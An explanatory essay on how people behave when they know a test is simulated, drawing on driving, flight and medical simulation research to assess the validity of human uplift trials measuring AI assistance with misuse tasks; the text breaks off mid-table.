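# How People Behave When They Know a Test Is Simulated, and What This Means for AI Uplift Trials

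## Response-process evidence and the problem of a known simulation

Simulations let researchers watch people handle situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage for real. Drivers sit in mock-up cars, medical students treat mannequins, and in recent years volunteers have attempted tasks that stand in for the work of a bioterrorist or a hacker, some with help from an AI system and some without. Participants nearly always know the situation is not real. If that knowledge changes what they do, their results may not show how people would behave in the real situation.

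*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of this kind, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), while the other half had only the internet. To imitate a novice picking up these skills without outside help, the researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and added irrelevant items to the inventory of materials.

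These volunteers have signed consent forms and completed safety training. They work four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped, for an hourly wage and a bonus if they complete the protocol. The virus they are trying to make is a harmless marker that would not interest the police. The volunteers stand in for people who would work in secret, at their own expense, toward an outcome they wanted.

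Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students, professionals and domain experts stand in for them as proxy participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of running uplift trials, and seven of the 16 studies the experts discussed concerned worst-case misuse. According to the paper, proxy participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of a real adversary.

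### Five sources of validity evidence

Educational testing has a well-developed vocabulary for discussing what a score means, much of it from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American professional bodies have published the *Standards* jointly since 1966, according to the *Testing Standards* page of one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition is free to read, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee appointed to revise it.

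The *Standards* treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted for a particular use, not of the test itself. The Cambridge trial's completion rates, for example, may be a good measure of what paid, supervised beginners achieve in eight weeks but a poor guide to what a beginner with harmful intent would achieve. Each interpretation needs its own evidence, and the *Standards* describe five sources of it.

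Evidence from test content concerns whether the tasks match what the test is supposed to cover. Active Site left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so its tasks cover only part of what a misuser would have to do. Evidence from internal structure concerns how the parts of a test relate to each other, such as whether people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others that should need the same skill. Evidence from relations to other variables links scores to something measured outside the test, such as prior training or later performance on the real job. For misuse, the most informative outside measure would be success at a real attack, which no experimenter can collect. Evidence from consequences concerns what happens when people act on the scores, as when a developer relaxes its safeguards because a trial found little effect.

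The remaining source is response-process evidence, which concerns whether examinees think and act during a test in the way the interpretation of its scores assumes. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, for example, the question is whether pupils reason through the problems or apply a memorized routine. Ercikan and Pellegrino (2017), in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, list several kinds of data that can provide this evidence: what examinees say about their own thinking, where they look, how long they take, and what they click on. Such data can show, among other things, whether examinees engaged with a question or simply guessed. Ercikan and Pellegrino hold that the other sources cannot replace this evidence. If the parts of a test agree closely but examinees are not doing the intended kind of thinking, the test measures something consistently,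 but no one knows what it is.

Simulation research seldom examines response processes. *What counts as validity evidence?* (Cook and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 217 studies of simulation-based assessment in the health professions and found response-process evidence in only 13, even though the review was limited to studies with at least two sources of evidence.

How volunteers approached the task matters for interpreting failures in the Cambridge trial, but not for showing that a novice can succeed. The *Standards* accept that some interpretations involve no claim about process, since the route is irrelevant if all that matters is whether someone solved the problem. A novice who produces the virus has shown that a novice can. But a volunteer may fail for lack of skill or lack of effort, and only lack of skill would reassure anyone about a determined misuser. Process also matters for estimating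 how many misusers would succeed, because that depends on how they would behave as well as on what they could do.

### Fidelity, and two ways for a simulator to be right

In testing, construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English produces it, because some pupils lose marks for their reading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the term to AI trials, with the example of assistance that raises scores through fluent or wordy text without improving the person's ability. A volunteer's awareness that nothing is at stake can also produce it. Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. The Cambridge trial has some of both, because its completion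 bonus influences scores and it leaves out the need for secrecy.

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation looks, sounds and handles like the real thing. Psychological fidelity is how well it produces the thoughts, feelings and decisions of the real task. A simulation can be high in either one and low in the other. For example, a pilot may be bored in a flight simulator with a perfect cockpit but completely absorbed in a crude one.

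Driving research has a further pair of terms, for comparing a simulator's measurements with those from a road. Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, assessed both with experienced and inexperienced drivers. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the real setting. It has relative validity if it shows differences between conditions in the same direction as the real setting, and ideally of similar size. Some invented average speeds show how a simulator can have one without the other:

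| Road | Real car | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Village street | 48 km/h | 57 km/h |
| Country road | 79 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Difference | 31 km/h | 33 km/h |

These imaginary drivers go about ten kilometers an hour too fast in the simulator, so it lacks absolute validity, and someone estimating how badly a pedestrian would be hurt in the village could not rely on it. But the drivers speed up on the country road by nearly the right amount, so a planner could use the simulator to learn how drivers respond to the change of road. If the simulator had given speeds of 57 and 55, it would have lacked relative validity as well.

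When real simulators work, they tend to resemble the table. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* concludes that simulated driving approximates road driving without exactly replicating it, and that researchers who need absolute values will generally have to measure on the road. But many simulators fall short of this. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* found absolute or relative validity for about half of the simulators in 44 studies, and non-valid results for a third. Driving researchers can check whether their simulator is valid by testing the same people in a real car, but misuse researchers have no equivalent real-world test.

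### Human uplift studies and the uplift ratio

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, usually by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. *Principles and Guidelines* contrasts two definitions of "uplift": a broad one from the research institute RAND, which includes any increase in human performance from AI access, and a narrower one from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which concerns bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. The choice of definition affects how much the simulation matters, because an undergraduate volunteer can belong to the population of interest under the broad definition but is always a substitute for a bad actor under the narrower one.

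For the size of the effect, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the uplift ratio *U*, which is assisted performance divided by unassisted performance:

*U* = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means the AI system made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds unaided but some succeed with AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. In the Cambridge trial, 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Only four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group succeeded, so one more success in the LLM group would have raised the ratio to 0.99.

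Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units, so it can be compared across studies that measured different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several ratios, including 2.53 and 1.70 for two of Anthropic's Claude models and 4.16 for the accuracy of novices in a computer-based study. Such comparisons need care, because the unassisted score limits how high the ratio can go. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees had two attempts at a common procedure with bacteria. Three of the five without AI succeeded, as did four of the five with AI, for a ratio of 1.33. If all five with AI had succeeded, the ratio would still have been only 1.67.

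The ratio has one convenient property for anyone worried about a known simulation. Suppose that knowing the task is not real multiplies assisted performance by some factor *a* and unassisted performance by some factor *h*. Then:

measured *U* = real *U* × (*a* / *h*)

If the two factors, *a* and *h*, are equal, they cancel. Suppose 30% of real misusers would succeed with AI and 10% without it, a ratio of 3. Volunteers who try half as hard in both groups might score 15% and 5%, which is still a ratio of 3. A trial can therefore be badly wrong about how many people would succeed and still get the ratio right. But if only the unassisted group tries less hard, the scores become 30% and 5%, and the ratio doubles to 6. A distortion that adds to scores instead of multiplying them does not cancel even when it is the same in both groups. Ten extra percentage points in each would give 40% and 20%,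 a ratio of 2. Randomization also doesn't ensure that *a* and *h* are equal, because groups that are alike at the start may still react differently to being in a study.

### Four changes that knowledge of a simulation can cause

Knowing that a test is simulated can change how much risk people take. A driver who cannot be hurt may take a bend faster than she would on a road, which improves her score if the researcher is timing her but worsens it if the researcher is counting collisions. In a misuse trial, the volunteer can attempt an unfamiliar step without fear of injury or arrest, where a real novice might hesitate or stop. Participants in Cambridge also had unlimited attempts at each task. But the volunteer must follow safety rules that a reckless misuser could ignore. Volunteers can also ask the AI system exactly what they want to know, whereas someone planning a crime may ask vaguely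 for fear that the company keeps records. That difference affects only the assisted group, so it would tend to inflate *U*.

A simulated test can also raise or lower effort. People may coast when a test has no consequences, and they earn an hourly wage whether or not the work goes well. But a wage and a timetable can keep people at a task they would have dropped at home. Active Site's participants, for example, attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that payment could "emulate the motivation that a malicious actor might have", but warn that it could attract people who come for the money and approach the experiment differently. They also propose basing the number of participants on persistence. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they would want at least 100 people in the AI group. But recruiting more people does not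 make any one of them keep going longer. Low effort can distort the ratio too. If the unassisted group gives up early and nobody in it succeeds, the result is flagged as a novel capability because of low effort rather than the AI system's power.

People who know they are in a test may also attend to how it awards points. A scoring artifact is a feature of a simulation or its scoring that lets people score well without the skill being tested. People can also raise their scores by breaking the study's rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that performance bonuses may tempt participants to do this, for instance by using commercial AI tools after hours when they are in the group without AI. This raises the unassisted score and so lowers *U*. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasional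 AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Attention to scoring can also lower a person's score if they guess wrong about what earns points. For example, a trainee who narrates every check aloud because she thinks the examiner is marking it may run out of time to care for the patient.

The last change comes from participants guessing what the study is about. Demand characteristics are cues that tell participants what a study is about and how they are expected to behave. An expectancy effect is a change in behavior or results caused by what participants believe a treatment will do. Drug trials can hide from patients which pill they got, but participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a chatbot. A volunteer with AI access may work harder because she thinks the researchers want it to help, or accept a wrong answer because she expects the system to be right. A volunteer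 without access may decide that the AI group is the more interesting half of the study, or try to prove that she can manage alone. Paskov and colleagues point out that expectations are not always a problem to remove, since people also have them about AI outside studies. A misuser may also overrate a chatbot, but has no researcher to please.

All four can affect the same person, and they can offset one another. A low completion rate might mean that volunteers could not do the task or that capable volunteers lost interest. Telling these apart requires evidence of how people worked, either from their own reports (think-aloud methods) or from records such as chat logs.

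Better equipment does not remove the difficulty. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said of the computer environments in a cybersecurity study that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The worry is reasonable, but the environment is only half of it. Active Site's volunteers handled real cells in a real laboratory, and they still knew from the consent form onward that they were in a trial. Driving research has a related warning in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, for which 30 experienced drivers drove two different simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. The simulators largely agreed with each other, to the point of absolute validity, and yet performance in them had little relation to performance on the road. (Errors of different kinds on the road were only weakly related to one another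 too, so part of the trouble may be that driving well is not a single skill.)

Good equipment can even make a misuse trial less like the attack it is meant to represent. A fully stocked laboratory is realistic for professional scientists, but a lone amateur would not have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose equipment based on an explicit account of who the attacker is and what that person could obtain. When their own volunteers got stuck, an expert in the room offered to help, which is another advantage few attackers could count on.

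## Risky behavior in driving and flight simulators compared with real vehicles

Driving studies offer some of the most direct evidence on how behavior changes when a danger is only simulated, because the same person can drive both a simulator and a real car. Researchers usually make this comparison to check whether a simulator is suitable for their experiments. The results can also help show whether people take more risks when nobody can be hurt, although a simulator's technical shortcomings can cause similar behavior.

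### How a paired validation study works

In a paired validation study, the same people drive matched routes in a simulator and on the road while instruments record the same measures in both. *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) reports such a study with 16 drivers in the Netherlands. The researchers rebuilt the roads and signs of a 42-kilometer route around The Hague for a simulator with a mock-up cabin, three screens and no moving base, and programmed light traffic like that on the real drives. Each participant drove twice in each setting. On one stretch, participants found their way with a navigation system or a paper map, and on another they drove with or without a phone call. The researchers used the remaining stretches to compare ordinary driving.

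This design allows two tests. For the phone call, one test asks whether people drove at a different speed in the simulator, averaged over the drives with and without a call. A difference in level counts against absolute validity. The other test asks whether the call changed people's speed by the same amount in both settings:

interaction = (simulator speed with call − simulator speed without) − (road speed with call − road speed without)

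If the interaction between phone use and setting is zero, a call has the same effect in the simulator as on the road, and the simulator has relative validity for phone calls. This would be the case if a call slowed people by 4 km/h in both settings, even if everyone drove too fast in the simulator.

Knapper's participants did drive faster in the simulator. These are their average speeds in km/h, with both road drives shown where the researchers compared ordinary driving:

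| Stretch | Real road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Town, no extra task | 44.3 and 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Motorway, no extra task | 101.1 and 100.9 | 104.3 |
| Town, navigation system | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Town, paper map | 47.5 | 49.0 |

Participants also drove faster in the simulator on the stretch with the phone call, whatever the speed limit. None of the interactions for average speed was statistically significant. Knapper and colleagues concluded that their simulator had relative but not absolute validity for studying distracted drivers' speed.

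### Why failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that people behave the same in the simulator and the real vehicle, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. If the test finds no significant difference, behavior in the two settings may match, or the study may have been too small to tell. Suppose people drive 4 km/h faster on average in a certain simulator, and this difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 km/h. A study with 16 drivers would miss the difference about half the time, while a study with 64 would almost always detect it.

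Interactions are even harder to detect than differences in level. If all four averages are equally noisy, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as wide as the one for the difference in level, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many drivers as detecting a difference in level of the same size. Relative validity, the kind most simulators are credited with, often rests on a null result from this weaker test, and a small study is more likely to produce a null result even when an interaction exists.

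The Dutch study found a non-significant interaction even though the effect was more than two thirds smaller in the simulator. Drivers with a paper map went 2.5 km/h faster than they did with the navigation system on the road, but only 0.7 km/h faster in the simulator. This still counted as evidence of relative validity. The phone results show how arbitrary the cutoff for significance can be. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme when there is no real difference, is below 0.05. The interaction for average speed in the 50 km/h zones had a p-value of 0.052 and counted as evidence for the simulator's validity, while the interaction for variation in speed in the 100 km/h zones had a p-value of 0.049 and counted against it.

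Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) searched the literature systematically for *Establishing driving simulator validity* and found that most studies inferred that a simulator was valid from non-significant results. They instead recommend equivalence tests or Bayes factors, which Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues explain in *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*. For an equivalence test, researchers decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large. If a road planner can tolerate an error of at most 3 km/h, an estimated difference of 1 km/h, give or take 1, shows equivalence, but an estimate of 1 km/h, give or take 5, does not. A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift belief from one hypothesis toward another, so it can support "no difference" as well as count against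 it.

The tolerable error depends on what the simulator is for. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (2024), which Himmels wrote with other colleagues, holds that validity makes sense only for a particular use and advises researchers to weigh differences from real driving by their practical importance.

Published counts of valid simulators have the same problems. Wynne and colleagues found absolute or relative validity in about half of their 44 studies, but they give a single figure for both kinds. They also found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* reports that only six of the 33 studies behind the review chapter *Simulator Validity* showed absolute validity, three of them for speed. Some of these six may have lacked the statistical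 power to find a difference, according to the paper. In Knapper and colleagues' table of 16 earlier studies of speed, 11 have relative validity but only one has absolute validity without qualification. Many of those studies did not state explicitly whether the simulator was valid, so Knapper and colleagues inferred it from the reported data.

### Speed, which drivers choose

Drivers on an open road can choose their speed, so speed is a natural measure of extra risk taking. Bella (2008), in *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, compared speeds at 11 sites on a road near Rome with those of 40 people driving a simulated copy. At nine sites the speeds did not differ significantly. The other two were the undemanding sites, where the road did little to limit speed. There, people drove significantly faster in the simulator, averaging at least 94 km/h. Bella attributes the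 extra speed to drivers perceiving risk differently on a simulated road.

The pattern fits that explanation. On a sharp bend, drivers in either setting have to slow down to stay on the road, so their attitude to danger has less effect on their speed. But the field speeds were measured with a speed gun, according to Knapper and colleagues' table, so the drivers on the real road were probably not the ones in the simulator. The nine agreements are also based on differences that were not statistically significant.

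Poor speed perception is another possible explanation. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026), which used a simulator with a real truck cabin and a motion platform, describes it as a well-known weakness that affects the data. A driver who underestimates her speed may drive faster without meaning to take more risk. This effect could also be clearest at high speed on easy roads, so we cannot tell from Bella's two sites which explanation is right.

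In the Dutch study, some of the speed gap may come from speedometers. A real car's speedometer can show more than the true speed, whereas the simulator recorded exactly the speed it displayed. Knapper and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a car shows 100 km/h while traveling at 95. The same percentage error would more than explain the gap of about 3 km/h on the motorway, but only about a third of the gap of nearly 7 km/h in town. Two observers also rode in the car during the road drives, which may have made people more careful. Knapper and colleagues also removed some simulated crashes from the data. That makes sense when comparing freely chosen speeds, but a study of risk should keep them.

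Drivers do not always go faster in simulators. Two of the 16 earlier studies in the Dutch table, from 1999 and 2010, found lower average speeds in the simulator than on the road, and several others had mixed results.

Newer work shows that the same people can look reckless on one measure and cautious on another. *Validation of lane-changing behaviour in a weaving section* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated driving on a stretch of expressway where cars joining and leaving cross each other's paths. Drones filmed 1,669 vehicles on the real road in Changsha, China, and 42 people drove a copy of it in a simulator in Turin. The simulator drivers tended to go faster, particularly on the ramps, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a weaker sense of speed. But they often waited for larger gaps before changing lanes. The average gap to the car behind in the new lane was 1.4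 seconds on the real road and more than 7 seconds in the simulator, although a few extremely long gaps inflate the simulator's average.

Caution alone does not explain why drivers waited for larger gaps in the simulator. Its rear view was poor, and Mao and colleagues think that drivers had trouble judging distances in the mirrors. These drivers also made more forced lane changes, where the other car was already alongside. The researchers had spaced the simulated cars two to eight seconds apart, so the tight gaps that people accepted in Changsha were rare in Turin. The two groups were also made up of different people. Twenty-six of the 42 simulator drivers were Italian, and the 16 Chinese drivers were younger and less experienced than typical Changsha drivers.

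Unlike the researchers in the small studies, Mao and colleagues had so much data that even trivial differences would be statistically significant. They had more than 900,000 speed readings from the road, so they tested much smaller samples of them. An equivalence test with a stated tolerance would have solved this problem without discarding readings.

### Lane keeping, which depends on what drivers see and feel

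Lane keeping is a weaker measure of the risks drivers are willing to take, because few people drift out of their lane on purpose. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues fitted a truck and a truck simulator with the same recording equipment. Drivers who had trained in a real truck got different overall scores on driving tests in the truck and the simulator. This difference does not necessarily mean that they were more reckless in one than in the other.

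Another explanation is that simulator drivers have fewer physical cues to help them steer. Drivers on a road can feel the car move sideways, a sensation that a simulator without a moving base can't reproduce. Moving platforms only partly solve this. *Does the testing environment matter?* (Papaioannou, 2026) compared carsickness on roads, on a test track and in a simulator, and found that people felt much less sick in the simulator. Its platform had too little room to reproduce the slow movements, below about half a cycle per second, that make people sickest, so it left out motion that people on the road could feel.

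*Practical Considerations* describes an experiment at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that compared three displays in one simulator. The display strongly affected how far away drivers could read a traffic sign, and it changed how they drove as they approached a speed limit. It made no significant difference as they approached a stop sign, though this result needs the same caution as the other non-significant ones. All of the drivers knew they were in a simulator, so that knowledge cannot explain why their responses to the speed limit differed between displays.

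On the motorway, Knapper's participants also varied their speed more in the simulator than on the road, with a standard deviation of 5.1 km/h against 3.2. Knapper and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that a constant speed may have been harder to hold in the simulator. Carelessness is still possible, since a driver who cannot crash may also pay less attention to the lane markings. But researchers cannot attribute a difference in lane keeping to carelessness unless they first account for the simulator's missing motion and poorer view.

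### Money and penalties in the simulator

If drivers speed in simulators because crashing has no consequences, adding a penalty for crashes should slow them down. Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) argue in *Experimental Economics and Choice in Transportation* that designed incentives in transport research give experimenters more control and help findings carry over to other settings. Experimental economists routinely pay people according to their choices for this reason. Dixit, Harb and colleagues (2015) used such methods in *Measuring risk aversion to guide transportation policy* to compare attitudes to risk in lotteries and driving simulators among students and members of the public.

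Harvey and Burnett (2019), in *The influence of incentives and instructions on behaviour in driving simulator studies*, tested whether penalties for poor driving and instructions to drive well would increase "presence", the extent to which people believed they were really driving. Neither significantly changed the presence ratings. This suggests that a penalty does not easily make a simulator feel real, but it leaves open whether a penalty makes people drive more safely, since someone who knows the drive is simulated may still slow down to protect her payment.

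Payments can also give participants a reason to drive less safely. In *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, Brown, Marshall and colleagues used a highly advanced simulator to repeat a test-track study of collision warnings. Participants followed another car and, when told to, looked away to read numbers from a display at their side. During one of these tasks, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped vehicle. Participants could earn up to $8.48 for keeping the right distance and up to $19.05 for reading the numbers correctly. They lost no money specifically for crashing, and most of the possible bonus was for reading the numbers, which took their eyes off the road.

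The simulator results resembled those from the test track. When the warning was due, for example, drivers were on average 2.12 seconds from a collision in the simulator and 2.06 seconds on the track. But this agreement is weak evidence about voluntary risk, because the procedure fixed the distance, the speed and the moment of distraction, which left drivers few choices. Brown and colleagues also dropped 20 of the 56 people they enrolled, mostly because these drivers were too far back or were not looking away when the event began. Some of them may have been the more cautious drivers.

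To test whether financial penalties make simulated driving more like real driving, a researcher could have the same people drive on a road, in a simulator without penalties, and in a simulator with a charge for every crash. If the charge brought their simulated speeds down to their road speeds, the minor consequences of simulated crashes would be a good explanation for the difference. These experiments did not make that comparison. Even if they had, the right charge would be hard to set, because no ethics board would approve one as harmful as a real collision.

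### Pilots and unexpected events

The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes criteria for qualifying flight simulators, including what kind of simulator each use requires. Driving has no such formal rules, and Himmels and colleagues want driving researchers to adopt something similar. But these criteria apply to the device, and a pilot may not take the same risks in a realistic simulator as in the air.

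Airline pilots also tend to know which emergencies to expect in a simulator, because their regular sessions cover a familiar set. A pilot may arrive expecting an engine failure and ready to respond to it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three of these emergencies, including a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Each pilot faced them both in the routine form used in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the routine versions, but their responses to the surprise versions were less appropriate and varied widely.

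The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study knew throughout that they were in a simulator, so the study separates the effect of surprise from the effect of knowing that an emergency cannot kill anyone. The results suggest that a scheduled test can overstate how well people will cope when they first have to recognize what is happening. They do not show whether pilots take more risk in a simulator than in an aircraft.

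A study of 18 pilots is weak evidence for general claims about flying, and it did not measure that difference. Researchers cannot stage a stall with passengers aboard to measure it, but they could compare more routine choices in simulators, such as whether a pilot abandons a badly aligned landing, with airline records of ordinary flights.

### What relative validity can support

A simulator with relative validity can show which way a change pushes behavior. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested a smartphone app that helps drivers time their approach to traffic lights. The app reduced speeding both in the simulator and on the road. Relative validity can also extend to social behavior. In *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, road users in linked simulators communicated without words in much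 the same way as people at similar places in a real city.

Simulators are less reliable for the size of an effect. The traffic-light app reduced speeding less on the road than in the simulator. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* says that researchers usually expect larger effects in simulators. But the paper map in the Dutch study had a smaller effect in the simulator than on the road, so dividing every simulated result by a standard factor would not work.

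Agreement between averages also doesn't mean that a simulator can identify dangerous individuals, because average errors can rise by the same amount in a simulator and on the road while different people make them. Costello, Barco and colleagues (*Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*) tested 61 people aged 66 to 92 in both settings, using the same system to record errors, and found only modest correspondence. The earlier study of 30 experienced drivers had a similar result.

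A simulator must match the road much more closely if it is used to estimate absolute risk. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so the simulator speeds from the Dutch town would overstate the energy in a crash by about a third. Forecasting the number of crashes also requires knowing how often drivers meet each hazard. Traffic and weather determine this on a road, but the experimenter sets it in a simulator. Brown's participants all met a stopped car within a single drive, so the study can't be used to estimate how often they would meet one on the way to work.

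Some of these errors can be corrected with road data. In *Transferability of driver speed and lateral deviation measurable performance*, Gemou (2013) had 36 trainee, novice and experienced drivers complete the same sessions in a simulator and in real traffic, then worked out how to convert the simulator's values into road values. Such conversions help engineers decide, for instance, at what speed a warning should sound. How closely the simulator matched the road depended on the drivers, the task and the type of road, but most of all on what Gemou measured, so a correction for speed cannot be reused for lane position.

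In an uplift trial, the share of volunteers who complete the task is an absolute figure, like speed in a driving simulator, while the uplift ratio compares two conditions, like the effect of a phone call on simulated driving. The ratio is more likely to be right because it stays the same if the simulation distorts both groups' results by the same proportion. But a trial conducted entirely in the artificial setting cannot show whether it does.

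## Physical stress in simulated and real emergencies

Driving researchers can compare how fast a person drives on a road and in a simulator. Doctors' decisions are harder to compare, because real emergencies arrive without warning and no two are alike. Many researchers in medicine and aviation have therefore compared stress instead. They reason that if a simulated emergency raises heart rate as much as a real one, people may also think and decide in similar ways.

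### What the body's signals measure

Heart rate is the simplest signal and changes within seconds. It rises with fear, but also when someone climbs stairs, presses on a patient's chest or speaks to an audience.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next. Its fast fluctuations, which repeat every 2.5 to 7 seconds, tend to shrink under stress. They mostly reflect the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body. The slower fluctuations are harder to interpret. Some researchers link them to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, and others to the balance between the two systems. Breathing, caffeine and some medicines also affect variability. Researchers often calculate it over five minutes, which is too long to isolate the effect of a ten-second decision.

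Saliva contains two more signals of stress, alpha-amylase and cortisol. Alpha-amylase, a digestive enzyme, increases within minutes when the sympathetic nervous system becomes active. Cortisol, a hormone, responds much more slowly. It peaks 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event begins and takes 40 to 60 minutes to return to normal once the event ends, according to *Psychophysiological fidelity* (Peek, Moore and Arnold, 2023). A sample taken at the end of a 15-minute exercise would miss the peak.

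Cortisol and amylase can give opposite impressions of the same exercise. *Cortisol and alpha-amylase as stress response indicators during pre-hospital emergency medicine training* followed 14 emergency physicians and 27 paramedics through five simulated emergencies in a row. Their amylase rose in every one, while their cortisol drifted downward and barely reacted. A researcher who measured only cortisol might have concluded that the simulations were not stressful.

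Time of day may explain part of the drift, since cortisol normally falls from a morning peak. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 21 pediatric emergency physicians. Their cortisol fell over afternoon and evening shifts without a serious resuscitation, but was higher after real resuscitations. Someone who compared a morning simulation with a nighttime emergency could therefore mistake an effect of the time of day for an effect of the simulation.

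### Clinicians with real patients and mannequins

Dias (2015), in *Nível de estresse durante o atendimento às emergências*, studied 28 internal medicine residents during 16 real and 16 simulated emergencies. He measured their heart rate, two blood pressure readings, alpha-amylase, a protein involved in inflammation, and self-reported anxiety. All five bodily measures rose significantly in the real emergencies, but only heart rate and the inflammation-related protein rose significantly in the simulated ones. In a direct comparison, however, neither the bodily changes nor the reported anxiety differed significantly between real and simulated emergencies. Dias concluded that simulation can create high psychological fidelity.

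That conclusion rests on a null result from a small study, as in much of the driving research. With 16 events of each kind, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The stress measures also correlated poorly with each other, so "the same level of stress" could mean different things for different measures.

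Average stress can also be similar in simulated and real procedures even when its timing differs. In *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure*, Baker, Bhalla and colleagues (2017) studied eight trainee anesthetists as they quickly put a patient to sleep and inserted a breathing tube in an operating theater, and as they performed the same procedure on a mannequin. They measured the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in the trainees' heartbeats, which they expected to rise with stress. In the theater, the ratio rose from 2.97 at rest to 7.74 during the insertion of the tube. In the simulation, it started higher and did not rise significantly. The average ratio over the whole procedure did not differ significantly between the two settings, and neither did reported anxiety.

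Baker and colleagues suggest that the trainees were nervous before the simulation because they expected something to go wrong, as it often does in training. They also asked each trainee which step had been the most stressful. In the theater, six of the eight named the step at which their own ratio had peaked, but only one did in the simulation. The simulated readings were nearly flat, so the highest point may have been partly due to chance, and there was little for the trainees to notice. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people read their bodies less well in a simulation.

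In some studies, the simulation was at least as stressful as the real procedure. *Heart rate responses in critical care trainees during airway intubation* (Ji, Langley and colleagues, 2023) used fitness trackers to compare the heart rates of 18 trainees in Melbourne during 191 real insertions of a breathing tube and one simulated insertion per trainee. At the moment of insertion, the median rise in heart rate was 16% with real patients and 26% with the mannequin. The p-value for the difference was 0.054, and Ji and colleagues called the two responses comparable.

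The trainees' individual results make this doubtful. The researchers excluded one trainee as an extreme outlier, and 12 of the remaining 17 reacted more strongly to the simulation than to real patients. The excluded trainee did too, with a rise of 59% in the simulation against a median of 27% with real patients. Of all 18 trainees, 13 reacted more to the simulation, four reacted more to real patients and one reacted equally to both. If neither setting were more stressful, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Even if the difference is real, the simulation may have been a harder case. The mannequin represented a deteriorating patient, whereas the researchers had expected most of the real insertions to be planned procedures.

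The clearest example of a simulation that was more stressful than real emergencies is an exam. In *Is the Advanced Trauma Life Support simulation exam more stressful*, Quilici, Pogetti and colleagues (2005) studied 18 surgical residents in São Paulo during the practical exam of a widely used course on treating injured patients, and again as they treated real patients in the emergency room. Heart rate and systolic blood pressure were significantly higher in the exam, at both the start and the end. The researchers excluded real patients who needed chest compressions or emergency chest surgery, so that physical effort would not distort the results. This was sensible, but it also removed some of the most frightening real cases.

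Peek and colleagues compared 51 real emergencies with 10 simulated ones among 12 clinicians who cared for newborns. Before and after each event, the clinicians rated how demanding it was and how able they were to manage it. Subtracting the demand rating from the ability rating gives a score from −5 to 5. A negative score is a "threat" appraisal, in which the demands seem to exceed the person's resources. The clinicians also completed an anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80.

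| Average score | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Ability minus demands, before | 0.88 | −0.10 |
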